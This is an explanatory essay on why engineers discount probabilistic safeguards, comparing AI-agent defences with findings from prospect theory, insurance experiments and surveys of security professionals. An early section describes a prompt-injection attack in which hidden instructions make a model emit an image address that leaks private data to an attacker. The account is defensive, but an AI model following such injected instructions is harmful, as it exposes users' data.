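# Why engineers discount probabilistic safeguards even when they outperform rigid ones

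## What is a probabilistic safeguard, and what does it mean for one to outperform a rigid one?

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, block or catch a harmful event. Some safeguards are rigid, meaning they apply a fixed rule and give the same result for the same input. A locked door is rigid because only the right key opens it. In computing, a list of permitted commands is rigid because only commands on the list can run. Engineers usually call such controls deterministic. Other safeguards are probabilistic, meaning their result or effect is a matter of likelihood. A guard who patrols a building at irregular hours will catch some burglars and miss others. A bank may use a statistical model to give each card payment a fraud score, but it will stop some honest purchases that score high and let through some thefts that score low.

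Many engineers trust rigid safeguards more than probabilistic ones, sometimes even when the probabilistic one would prevent more harm. This attitude is easy to find in current writing about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending email, rather than only producing text. Ewing (2026) argues in *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* that the usual protections for agents amount to guesses, and that a real security program needs "rigid rules, not probabilistic predictions". The direct evidence on whether engineers lean this way more than other people do is mixed.

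Ewing's list of dangers includes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent acts against its user. Microsoft (2025) divides its defences against prompt injection into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to work but may not stop every instance. A deterministic defence can guarantee that "a particular attack will not succeed", even when the AI model behaves unpredictably. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible because they offer "hard guarantees", but it calls the deterministic detection of prompt injection an open research problem.

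A guarantee rules out only a stated class of failures, and only if stated assumptions hold. In one attack that an outside researcher reported to Microsoft, hidden instructions could make the model output an image whose web address contained the user's private data. The user's browser would then fetch the image, sending the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft blocked that technique outright, which closes the route whatever the model does, but other routes can remain, such as a tool that can write to a public code repository.

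### Same verdict, right verdict, proof

"Deterministic" has several meanings in security. At the 2026 RSAC conference, Dean Sysman of the security company Axonius applied it to computer systems because practitioners can predict what they will do, according to ITPro's *Systems are deterministic, people are probabilistic* (2026). Elsewhere it can mean that a control gives the same verdict every time, that it gives the right verdict, or that it has a mathematical proof. A safeguard can have any one of these properties without the others.

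In computer science, "deterministic" means only that the same input always produces the same output. A smoke alarm with a flat battery is deterministic, because it always stays silent, even in a fire. *Detective control implementations*, a page in the guide to handling security incidents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how easily repeatability is confused with correctness. It contrasts two ways of raising an alert. Behavioural detection uses machine learning to make inferences, so an alert may not reflect a real event. Rule-based detection is deterministic; customers set the exact parameters, "and that is certain".

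The sentence may mean only that customers know exactly what will trigger the alert. But it comes right after the warning that a behavioural alert may be false, so a reader will naturally conclude that a rule-based alert is true. The guide's own example of a rule does not support that conclusion. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, compares the internet address behind a request with a list of suspect addresses and raises an alert if it finds a match. The match is certain, but how reliably it indicates an attack depends on how good the list is, and an attacker using an unlisted address does not trigger the rule.

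AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* explains how customers can silence alerts that keep turning out false. One alert fires whenever a process inside a container (a sealed-off package of software) communicates with the Docker socket, the channel that controls the containers on a machine. Some containers have legitimate reasons to do this, so the alert fires falsely each time they do.

Rules also err by letting harm through. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a spending rule that blocks any purchase an agent makes over $500 and asks the user to confirm anything between $100 and $500. The rule is predictable and easy to test, but it will stop a legitimate $510 purchase and allow a fraudulent $90 one. The paper's harder case is an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. A simple rule about reading and sending cannot distinguish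 between a user who wants a summary sent to a colleague and an attacker who is stealing the document.

A system built on probabilities can also be perfectly repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a language model, set to always pick the most probable next word, received the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server handled requests in batches of different sizes, and batch size changed how the arithmetic rounded. After engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix added no information to the model, so any mistake in that answer would have been repeated 1,000 times.

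A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs or actions into classes such as safe and dangerous. It can also give the same input the same score every time, as long as its owners don't change it. It is still a probabilistic safeguard, because its designers can estimate what share of harmful inputs it will catch but cannot say beforehand which ones.

Proof is a stronger property than either of these, but a narrower one than the word suggests. In a post for startups, AWS urges "deterministic verification, not just probabilistic safeguards", where verification means checking by formal logic. Such a proof shows that a program conforms to its specification, the written statement of what it should do. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function that subtracts one from a number, though its name indicates that it adds one.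 The function is provably correct if the specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a larger test. AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The author had another AI agent test the program on malformed files, with over 105 million runs in all. The proved code showed no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified, and the other was in Lean's own supporting software, which every Lean program relies on being correct.

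A safeguard that uses formal logic can still be probabilistic if an uncertain step comes before the logic. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) advertises a tool that checks an AI model's answers against a company's written policies, and promises both "provable assurance" and accuracy of up to 99%. The tool must translate ordinary language into formal logic before it can prove anything, and AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that users set a confidence threshold to deal with uncertainty in that translation. Even if the deduction is always valid, the safeguard as a whole still has an error rate.

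### Where the chance comes in

Probabilistic safeguards are uncertain in different ways. A statistical classifier may give the wrong verdict. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, was trained on known attack techniques in several languages, so it may miss a new technique that doesn't resemble them closely enough. People have to test it to estimate its miss rate, the share of harmful events it lets through.

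A random audit is different because the inspection itself may be strict and exact, and the only uncertainty is which cases are inspected. If auditors examine a random 10% of expense claims and recognise every fraudulent claim they examine, the miss rate is 90% by design. That gives little protection against a single fraud, but an employee who files 20 fraudulent claims has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of escaping every audit.

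Randomised defence uses chance to keep an opponent from planning. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) point out that no airport can cover everything at all times, and that an adversary can watch a regular patrol and plan around it. Since August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used the team's software to randomise vehicle checkpoints and the routes of dog patrols.

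The software calculates the odds as well as randomizing, and a small invented example shows why. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors, a break-in causes a loss of 3 through door A or 1 through door B, and the burglar knows the guard's habits. If the guard always watches A, the burglar uses B and the loss is 1. If the guard tosses a coin, the burglar tries A and the average loss rises to 1.5. If the guard watches A three-quarters of the time, the average loss is 0.75 whichever door the burglar tries. Randomizing therefore beats the rigid rule here only when someone has worked out the odds.

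Software engineers use the same idea in address randomisation, which places parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory so that an attacker has to guess where they are. Microsoft lists it among its standard protections against memory bugs, so engineers' wariness of probabilistic safeguards does not extend to every use of chance.

### Working out which does better

The miss rate describes only one kind of error. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that a safeguard flags or blocks, and the base rate is how common harmful events are among all the events it examines. Expected harm puts these together by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its cost and adding up the results. NIST (2016), the US standards agency, used this method to score systems that recognise speakers by voice. Per event examined:

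expected harm = (cost of a miss × base rate × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose an AI agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1%. A fixed rule covers 6 of the 10 and stops those 6 every time. If we generously assume that it never stops a harmless action, its miss rate is 40% and its false-alarm rate is zero. A classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly stops about 50 of the 9,990 harmless actions, for a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. In total, the rule misses 4 dangerous actions, while the classifier misses 1 and raises about 50 false alarms.

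The classifier has 3 fewer misses than the rule but 50 more false alarms, so it outperforms the rule whenever a miss is more than 50/3, or about 17, times as harmful as a false alarm.

| Cost of one miss | Cost of one false alarm | Harm under the rule | Harm under the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20 | $40,000 | $11,000 |
| $200 | $20 | $800 | $1,200 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

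The top row might describe an agent that can delete customer records, where a false alarm takes an engineer a few minutes to handle. In the middle row the dangerous actions are only nuisances, and in the bottom row each wrongful stop holds up something expensive. The choice of costs can change which safeguard wins. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 voice recognition contest, uses the same formula with the two costs set equal, and at equal costs the rule would win the example by 4 to 51. The break-even ratio also depends on the base rate, because when dangerous actions are rarer, there are more harmless ones to stop by mistake.

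The classifier's 9 out of 10 is an average, which explains some of the unease about it. If each dangerous action has an independent 10% chance of being missed, the classifier will catch all 10 in about 35% of batches, and in about 1.3% it will miss 4 or more and do no better than the rule. Independence is a strong assumption, because a classifier tends to miss similar actions together, but the rule still misses 4 in every batch.

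A better argument for the rule concerns which actions it covers. Suppose nine of the dangerous actions would cost $1,000 each, the tenth would cost $100,000, and the rule covers the tenth. The rule then leaves $4,000 of harm. The classifier, with a 10% chance of missing each action, leaves an expected $10,900 from misses and another $1,000 from false alarms at $20 each. It still catches more dangerous actions than the rule does, but its expected cost is about three times as high, so the number of catches is not enough to show which safeguard is better.

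Here, a probabilistic safeguard outperforms a rigid one when it leaves less expected harm at a comparable burden under the conditions of use. Burden means the money, delay and human attention that a safeguard requires even when it makes no mistakes. If burden didn't count, a team of experts studying every action for an hour would outperform almost any other safeguard. The conditions of use matter because error rates can change when events differ from those on which they were measured. A classifier that misses 10% of an agent's unintentional mistakes may miss far more when an attacker can keep trying, and a rule that covered 6 out of 10 dangers last year may cover a smaller share once the agent has new tools.

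## Why do people undervalue protection that usually works?

To someone who cared only about expected harm, a safeguard that stops 99% of harmful events would be worth 99% as much as one that stops them all. In experiments going back to the 1970s, people have usually discounted the imperfect option by much more than 1%. Few of those experiments involved safeguards, though. Most used gambles or insurance policies, and their relevance to safeguards depends on the options participants were given.

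### The last one percent

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the basic pattern in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 95 people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds (roughly a month's income for a family at the time) and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble pays more on average (3,200), but 80% of them took the certain sum. The same people then chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Both chances were a quarter of what they had been, so a consistent chooser would pick the same prize both times. This time 65% chose the 4,000.

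Kahneman and Tversky named this the certainty effect. People value a step from likely to certain more than an equal step between two uncertain levels. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put the effect into a formula. They proposed that people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight, w(p), and not by its probability p:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

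If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. When g is below 1, people give rare events more weight than their probability and likely events less. Tversky and Kahneman studied the choices of 25 graduate students and estimated g at 0.61 for gains. For a 99% chance, 0.99^0.61 is 0.994 and 0.01^0.61 is 0.060. Their sum, 1.054, raised to the power 1/0.61, is 1.090, and 0.994 divided by 1.090 is about 0.91. A certain gain has a weight of 1, so being one percentage point short of certainty lowers the weight by about 9%. Going from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.005, so the last percentage point adds about 17 times as much weight.

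That calculation uses the formula outside the range of 5% to 95%, the only range where Tversky and Kahneman vouched for its fit. They warned that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. The students also discounted less than the formula implies. Their median value for a 99% chance of $200 was $188, which is 6% less than $200, while the fitted curves predict about $180.

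Safeguards protect against losses, for which the estimate of g was 0.69. With that value, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.04, four times its probability. The students rated a 1% chance of losing $200, an average loss of $2, as bad as losing $3 outright. They rated a 1% chance of losing $400, an average loss of $4, as bad as losing $14. These answers are 1.5 and 3.5 times the average loss, so people will probably overpay to remove a small remaining risk, but it is unclear by how much.

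The same psychology can work against a rigid safeguard when its drawback is certain. When Kahneman and Tversky changed the gains in their first gamble to losses, 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. An engineer who knows that a strict rule will delay a product, and thinks that leaving it out will probably cause a breach, faces a similar choice. The breach has to be likely, though, because the students in the 1992 experiment mostly preferred the small certain loss when the chance of loss was 10% or less.

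The effect also appears among experienced people and when no odds are stated. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices about the next day's movement in the Dow Jones share index. In the first, 68% took a certain $25,000 over a bet that would pay $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. The second choice was the same, except that neither option paid anything if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. This removed the same $25,000 from both options, but 77% now preferred the bet on $75,000. The managers dealt with risk for a living, though they were not engineers.

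### Insurance that might not pay

Experiments on insurance come closer to safeguards, because a policy is a form of protection and an experimenter can give it a failure rate. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997), in *Probabilistic Insurance*, asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a house that would cost $125,000 to replace, with a 1 in 200 chance of fire each year. The median student would pay up to $700 a year for full cover. The students then considered a policy with a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay after a fire. The company would draw a two-digit number at random, and a customer whose social security number ended in those digits would get nothing. The median student would pay up to $500 a year for that policy.

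The $200 difference, a cut of 29%, is far out of proportion to the added risk. The yearly chance of an unpaid fire is 1 in 20,000 (1/200 × 1/100), which for a $125,000 house adds an expected loss of $6.25 a year. Someone who gives up $200 to avoid that chance is treating the loss of the house as a $4 million loss. By the same arithmetic, paying $700 for full cover against a 1 in 200 chance of fire treats it as a loss of only $140,000.

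Other versions of the question gave similar results. When the house cost $250,000, the median fell from $1,300 to $900. 144 students wanted 30% off car insurance for the same 1% risk, and 75 money managers wanted 25% off insurance for an international investment.

A reasonable fear of ruin explains little of these discounts. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a large loss can matter out of proportion to its size, so it can be sensible to pay more for insurance than the average claim. But the same fear raises the price a person will pay for full cover, and a policy that removes 99% of the feared risk is still worth about 99% as much to that person. Wakker and colleagues proved this approximation under the theory's usual assumptions. With one common formula for the value of money, the predicted price was half a cent below $693, which is $700 less 1%. They also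 tried 20 formulas, some with extreme aversion to large losses, and the largest reduction was 1.4%.

Decision weights predict the discount much more accurately. A fire that the insurer doesn't pay for is 100 times rarer than a fire, but people strongly overweight very small chances. On a weighting curve fitted to earlier experiments, the unpaid fire gets about a quarter of the weight of a fire. The predicted discount is then 23% to 25%, close to what the students and money managers asked for.

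Wakker and colleagues also found that people dislike a small chance of not being paid more than they dislike a small shortfall in every payment. They had 57 business students in Chicago price three policies on the $125,000 house. One gave full cover, one paid 99% of every claim, and one had a 99% chance of paying each claim in full. The last two leave the same expected loss. The median student valued the policy that always paid 99% at 95% of the value of full cover, and the policy that paid in full 99% of the time at only 50%.

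That resembles an engineer's preference for a control with a known gap over one that fails at random, but the two cases differ in how large the failures can be. A policy that pays 99% of every claim leaves only a small loss after each disaster. A rigid rule stops some attacks and lets others through whole, so its failures can be as large as a classifier's.

All those answers were hypothetical. Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues (2014) used real money in *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance*. Their 181 participants in Germany imagined inheriting a coin collection worth €800, with a 5% risk of theft. One of them, chosen by lottery at the end, would own the real collection and receive its value in cash unless a second draw determined that it had been stolen. Everyone stated the most they would pay for each of four policies that differed only in the chance that the insurer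 would fail to pay. A price sealed in an envelope beforehand determined whether a bid was high enough, so participants had no reason to bid above or below their true limit.

| Chance that the insurer doesn't pay | Median bid | Mean bid | Average claim paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €54 | €92 | €40.00 |
| 1% | €49 | €69 | €39.60 |
| 2% | €40 | €57 | €39.20 |
| 3% | €29 | €46 | €38.80 |

Among the 168 people who wanted insurance, a 1% default risk lowered the median bid by 9% and the mean by 25%. The drop in the median is much smaller than in the hypothetical surveys, but it is still about nine times what expected utility theory predicts, and a 3% risk lowered the median by 46%. It isn't clear that using real money caused the smaller drop. The participants saw all four policies side by side, which may have encouraged evenly spaced answers, and each had only a 1 in 181 chance of owning the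 collection. Nobody in this experiment had to answer to an employer for a bad choice, so people can discount imperfect protection without fear of blame.

Most participants discounted the risky policies but didn't reject them outright. Only 6 of the 168 refused every policy that carried a default risk, and 129 would pay something for all four. But Zimmer and colleagues calculated that an insurer with customers like these would be worth 42% more to its shareholders with no default risk than with a 1% risk. If buyers of security products think the same way, sellers have a commercial reason to offer guarantees, even if the guaranteed product doesn't prevent more harm.

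### Closing one route completely

Zero-risk bias is the tendency to prefer eliminating one risk to achieving a larger reduction in risk overall. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber measured the appeal of eliminating a risk in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (1987). Parents said they would pay an extra $2.38 for a bottle of insecticide that cut the risk of two kinds of poisoning from 15 to 5 per 10,000 bottles, and an extra $8.09 for one that cut it to zero. Preventing the last 5 cases was worth $5.71 to them, more than twice as much as preventing the first 10.

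In *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste* (1993), Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther found that some people would accept more cases of cancer overall to eliminate the risk at one site. Their respondents ranked plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing 8 cases of cancer a year and the other 4. Two of the plans would prevent 6 cases. A third would prevent only 5, but that included all 4 at the second site. 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the more effective plans.

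A rigid safeguard usually closes one route and leaves others open, as Microsoft's block on data-leaking images did. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how people value such protection in *Response Mode, Framing, and Information-Processing Effects in Risk Assessment* (1982). Some participants read about a disease that would strike 20% of the population and a vaccine that protected half of those who took it. Others read about two strains, each striking 10%, and a vaccine that gave complete protection against one strain and none against the other. Both vaccines cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of the participants offered complete protection against one strain would take the vaccine, compared with 40% of those offered the vaccine that protected half its recipients.

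Kahneman and Tversky called this pseudocertainty. The vaccine experiment is closer than any gamble to the choice between rigid and probabilistic safeguards, because it compares full protection against part of a danger with partial protection against all of it, and the total protection is equal. It also suggests why it matters how a safeguard is described. Wakker and colleagues point out that all real insurance is probabilistic, since policies exclude wars and insurers can go bankrupt, but sellers rarely describe it that way. People discount the protection when someone spells out the risk. A classifier often comes with a measured miss rate, which makes its risk explicit, while a list of permitted commands is usually described by what it blocks.

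### Unknown odds and dreaded hazards

In the insurance experiments, people knew that the failure rate was exactly 1%. Engineers usually don't know a classifier's failure rate that precisely. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described how people behave when they don't know the odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to draw from the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No estimate of the unknown mixture justifies both choices, because if that urn has fewer than 50 red balls, it has more than 50 black ones. Ellsberg put such questions informally to colleagues, and later experiments confirmed the preference, now called ambiguity aversion.

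Craig Fox and Amos Tversky showed in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995) that ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, depends on comparison. Students who priced bets on two urns, for a prize of $100, offered about $24 for the urn with known odds and $15 for the one with unknown odds. When each student saw only one urn, both prices were about $18. Engineers choosing between two controls compare them directly, like the students who saw both urns.

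It isn't obvious whether ambiguity aversion should turn engineers against probabilistic safeguards or rigid ones. A classifier often comes with a tested miss rate, while a list of forbidden commands often doesn't, yet engineers may feel surer of the list because they can read it. Tversky and Kahneman mention that people often prefer a bet with vague odds in their own area of competence to a bet on pure chance with clear odds. Engineers might likewise prefer rules they have written themselves, but this is a guess, because the evidence comes from betting.

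Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) is less directly relevant because it concerns hazards, not protections. Slovic identified two main factors behind perceived risk from people's ratings of many hazards. They are dread, which includes lack of control and the potential for catastrophe, and unfamiliarity, which includes dangers that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, and the League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' ratings followed estimates of yearly deaths much more closely than the public's did. By analogy, people might distrust a learned classifier because it is new and they can't see inside it, and might worry about one dramatic miss more than its expected harm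 warrants.

### Warnings that are sometimes wrong

In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) ran an experiment with all the parts of a probabilistic safeguard: misses, false alarms and a protective step that costs money. Their 207 participants, mostly students at the University of Arkansas, each started with $25. Drawing a black ball would cost them $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection. They could bid for a hint about the ball's colour from a "gremlin" chosen at random from a small group. Some gremlins told the truth, some always said "black", which produced false alarms, and some always said "white", which produced misses. The participants knew how many of each kind were in the group.

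If the chance of black is 10%, a participant without protection loses $2 on average. With a perfect hint, the participant pays $5 one time in ten and never loses the $20, for an average cost of $0.50, so the hint is worth $1.50. A hint with a 20% miss rate and no false alarms is worth $1.20. A hint with a 20% false-alarm rate and no misses is worth only $0.60, because the participant pays $5 needlessly 18% of the time.

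On average, the participants bid close to the correct values, but they overpaid for poor hints and underpaid for good ones. They also reacted about equally to misses and false alarms, whatever the odds of a black ball. When black was unlikely (10% or 20%), they overpaid by an average of 61 cents for hints whose only fault was false alarms.

They also did not pay extra for certainty. On average, they bid 26 cents less for perfect hints than the hints were worth, a gap small enough to be chance. This is evidence against a general rule that people overvalue perfect protection. However, *Belief Updating and the Demand for Information*, a 2018 paper by Sandro Ambuehl and Shengwu Li, did find a premium for completely certain signals in an experiment where participants only had to guess a hidden state. One possible reason the bidders showed no premium is that working out what a hint is worth takes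 several steps, while an insurance question states the 1% chance of failure directly.

People's response to the hints looks more like the certainty effect. When every gremlin was honest and the hint was "white", only 5% bought protection. When some gremlins always said "black", a "white" hint was just as reliable, since only an honest gremlin would give it, but 28% bought protection. When asked to explain their choices, 70 participants mentioned the presence or share of dishonest gremlins. Ugarov and colleagues conclude that many people don't distinguish between the two kinds of error. If users of a security classifier think the same way, its false alarms will make them doubt its all-clears, even when it rarely misses a threat.

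Ugarov and colleagues add that people who give too little thought to false alarms when they choose a warning system may later find it too sensitive and start ignoring it. They mention the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where 11 workers died in a blowout in 2010. Its general alarm had been off so that false alarms would not wake people at night.

### Trust after a visible mistake

The gremlins' error rates were known in advance, but people often learn about a system's errors by watching it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In one experiment, participants chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts of business students' performance or to a person's. About two-thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it,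 compared with about a quarter of those who had. The aversion persisted even among people who had seen the algorithm outperform the human.

Both options in the experiment were probabilistic, and the human made larger errors, so the result doesn't prove that people distrust probabilistic safeguards. A rigid rule is also an algorithm, so algorithm aversion could just as well make people distrust a rule after its first visible failure. The finding applies most directly to a choice between a classifier and a human reviewer.

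Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found something closer to the certainty effect in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (2020). People care a great deal about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, and less about each further increase in error, which favours any method with a chance of being exactly right. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 2, while a human is exactly right half the time and off by 5 the other half. The algorithm has the smaller average error, 2 against 2.5. But if people's displeasure equals the square root of the error, the human causes less of it on average, 1.12 against 1.41. A rule that works perfectly on the cases it covers might have the same advantage over a classifier, though Dietvorst and Bharti studied forecasts, not safeguards.

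Other researchers have found that people favour advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore had participants guess a person's weight from a photograph and then revise the guess after receiving advice. Participants moved their guesses about 45% of the way towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, and about 30% when they believed the same advice came from other people. These participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference from Dietvorst and colleagues' results.

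The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) attempted to reconcile the conflicting findings. It covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, it found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't need personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. When people consider AI less competent, they prefer a human. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) also looked for differences between types of AI, fields of use and periods, and did not treat aversion as a fixed trait.

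Screening payments or an AI agent's commands is an impersonal task. If the pattern in the meta-analysis extends to safeguards, people should accept a classifier for such work when they believe it is more capable than a human reviewer. Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments suggest that a few visible misses could destroy this belief, even if the reviewer would have missed more.

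## Do engineers and security professionals share these biases?

Almost none of the participants in those experiments chose safeguards for a living. Researchers have since asked security professionals similar questions, and their answers look much like everyone else's, but there is much less evidence on engineers.

### The original gambles, given to security staff

In *Biases in Security Risk Management* (2021), De Wit, Pieters and colleagues gave 69 security professionals the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, with the money in euros. They recruited the participants from two Dutch security conferences, a university safety research group and a company that installs security systems. In the first problem, the professionals could take a guaranteed €2,400 or a gamble with a 33% chance of €2,500, a 66% chance of €2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble pays €9 more on average,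 but 80% took the guaranteed sum, compared with 82% in the original study.

The same people then answered a version about their own work. They imagined being responsible for security and chose between a measure with an 80% chance of cutting incidents by 95% and one certain to cut them by 70%. The first measure would cut incidents by 76% on average. Here 54% chose the certain cut, compared with 75% who had preferred certainty in the matching choice about money.

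That looks like a weaker preference for certainty, but detecting the certainty effect requires comparing two choices. The table shows the share who picked the safer option, first when it was certain and then when it was only slightly more likely than the alternative.

| Safer option | Original participants, money | Professionals, money | Professionals, incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (or a 70% cut) for certain | 80% | 75% | 54% |
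| The same with a 25% chance | 35% | 38% | 22% |
| 2,400 (or a 90% cut) for certain | 82% | 80% | 63% |
| The same with a 34% chance | 17% | 47% | 36% |

In the first pair, when the safer option was no longer certain, its share fell by 37 points among professionals choosing between amounts of money and by 32 points among those choosing between cuts in incidents. The security wording made professionals more willing to gamble overall, but most of the certainty effect remained. In the second pair, the effect was much smaller among professionals than among the original participants, at 33 points compared with 65.

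One bias, the preference for gambling to avoid a certain loss, disappeared when the losses were security incidents instead of money. 84% of the professionals preferred an 80% chance of losing €4,000 to a certain loss of €3,000, but only 43% preferred an 80% chance of 100 incidents a year to a certain 75. The majority therefore chose the option with fewer expected incidents. De Wit and colleagues infer that security staff don't experience an incident the way they experience losing money.

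Age, years of experience and security training made no significant difference to how often people followed the expected pattern. Education did, but oddly, the more educated group followed it more often. People with a bachelor's degree or higher did so in an average of 6.2 of nine security choices, compared with 4.6 for those with an associate degree. Only eight people were in the less educated group, so the difference could easily be due to who happened to take part.

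The sample is small enough to hide real differences, since with groups of this size the margin of error on the gap between 80% and 82% is about 13 points either way. The researchers also told participants that the survey would test Kahneman and Tversky's theory, which may have made anyone who knew the famous problems wary. Several participants objected afterwards that "this is not the way decisions are made", because real decisions involve time pressure and missing information.

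The result is also hard to apply to classifiers because the risky measure in the survey either works very well or does nothing. A classifier with a 24% miss rate has the same average effect, but if it faces 1,000 attacks and its misses are independent, it will stop about 760 and very rarely fewer than 720. The choice would then be between a certain cut of 70% and an almost certain cut of more than 70%. Someone who sensibly avoids risking a security budget on a single gamble could still accept that classifier.

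### Professionals against students

De Wit and colleagues compared their professionals with people who had answered four decades earlier. In *Experimental Elicitation of Risk Behaviour amongst Information Security Professionals*, Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2015) tested both groups at the same time, using 54 professionals with an average of nine years in the industry and 58 students from Royal Holloway, University of London. The paper calls the students "the general population", which is too broad a label for students from one university.

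The professionals and the students stated the most they would pay to avoid each of 12 gambles that could only lose money. For a 5% chance of losing $50, an expected loss of $2.50, the professionals offered $7.59 on average and the students $7.72, both about three times the expected loss. The professionals came closer to the expected loss than the students did in 11 of the 12 gambles.

In Mersinas and colleagues' experiment, professionals disliked ambiguity more consistently than students did, but less strongly where both groups showed it. When both the odds and the size of the loss became vague, the professionals raised their offers at all three levels of risk. The students raised theirs at only two, but by more than the professionals did at those levels. On the gamble with an average 5% chance of loss, the professionals' offers rose from $7.59 to $8.52 and the students' from $7.72 to $12.76.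 These results support a narrower claim than Mersinas and colleagues' conclusion that professionals worry more about ambiguity than other people do. If that conclusion is right, professionals might be especially wary of a classifier whose error rate is unknown.

Experience didn't make people more consistent either. Participants also chose between pairs of gambles, and depending on the pair, 32% to 52% of the professionals who preferred one gamble had offered more money to avoid it than to avoid the other. The students were no less consistent overall. The researchers also warned half the participants that someone would evaluate their choices, to see whether this made them more cautious. The warning had no detectable effect, perhaps because a line of text in an online survey puts less pressure on people than a real boss would.

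Professionals' preferences also differ by role. When the researchers offered a 10% improvement in either a system's security or its operability, meaning how much working time it delivers, 13 of 16 managers chose operability, while 8 of 11 compliance, risk and privacy staff chose security. An average across all professionals therefore depends heavily on how many people in each role answered.

### Halving a risk or removing it

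The best evidence against a special preference for certainty among security staff comes from the same team's next experiment. In *Measuring Attitude towards Risk Treatment Actions amongst Information Security Professionals*, Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues (2016) tested 78 current and former students of Royal Holloway's master's programme in information security, most of whom worked in the field. For each risk, participants said how much they would pay to halve the chance of loss, halve the size of the loss, or eliminate the risk. Half of the questions were plain gambles, and the rest described a threat to an asset worth $75,000.

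| Risk | Mean offer to halve the chance | Mean offer to halve the loss | Mean offer to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing $50 | $8.77 | $7.95 | $8.56 |
| 15% chance of losing $50 | $8.63 | $9.03 | $8.62 |
| 50% chance of losing $50 | $11.73 | $11.55 | $13.06 |
| 5% threat to the asset | $7,765 | $10,534 | $12,141 |
| 15% threat to the asset | $10,753 | $12,783 | $16,132 |
| 50% threat to the asset | $17,241 | $19,063 | $25,693 |

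Removing a risk prevents twice as much expected loss as halving it, so a person who cared only about expected loss would pay twice as much to remove it. Someone with zero-risk bias would pay more than that, and so would someone who followed Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula for losses. Under that formula, cutting a 5% chance to 2.5% removes only about 35% of its weight, so removing it entirely is worth nearly three times as much. These professionals paid about the same for both when the risk was a gamble with a 5% or 15% chance of loss. In the security scenarios, they paid about one and a half times as much to remove the risk as to halve its chance. The parents in the insecticide study did the reverse, paying most for the last few cases.

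Mersinas and colleagues offer three explanations. Security staff may see their job as reducing risk, and think paying to eliminate it is someone else's responsibility. They may doubt that anyone can eliminate a risk completely. Or they may dislike handing control to another party, as a company does when it buys insurance.

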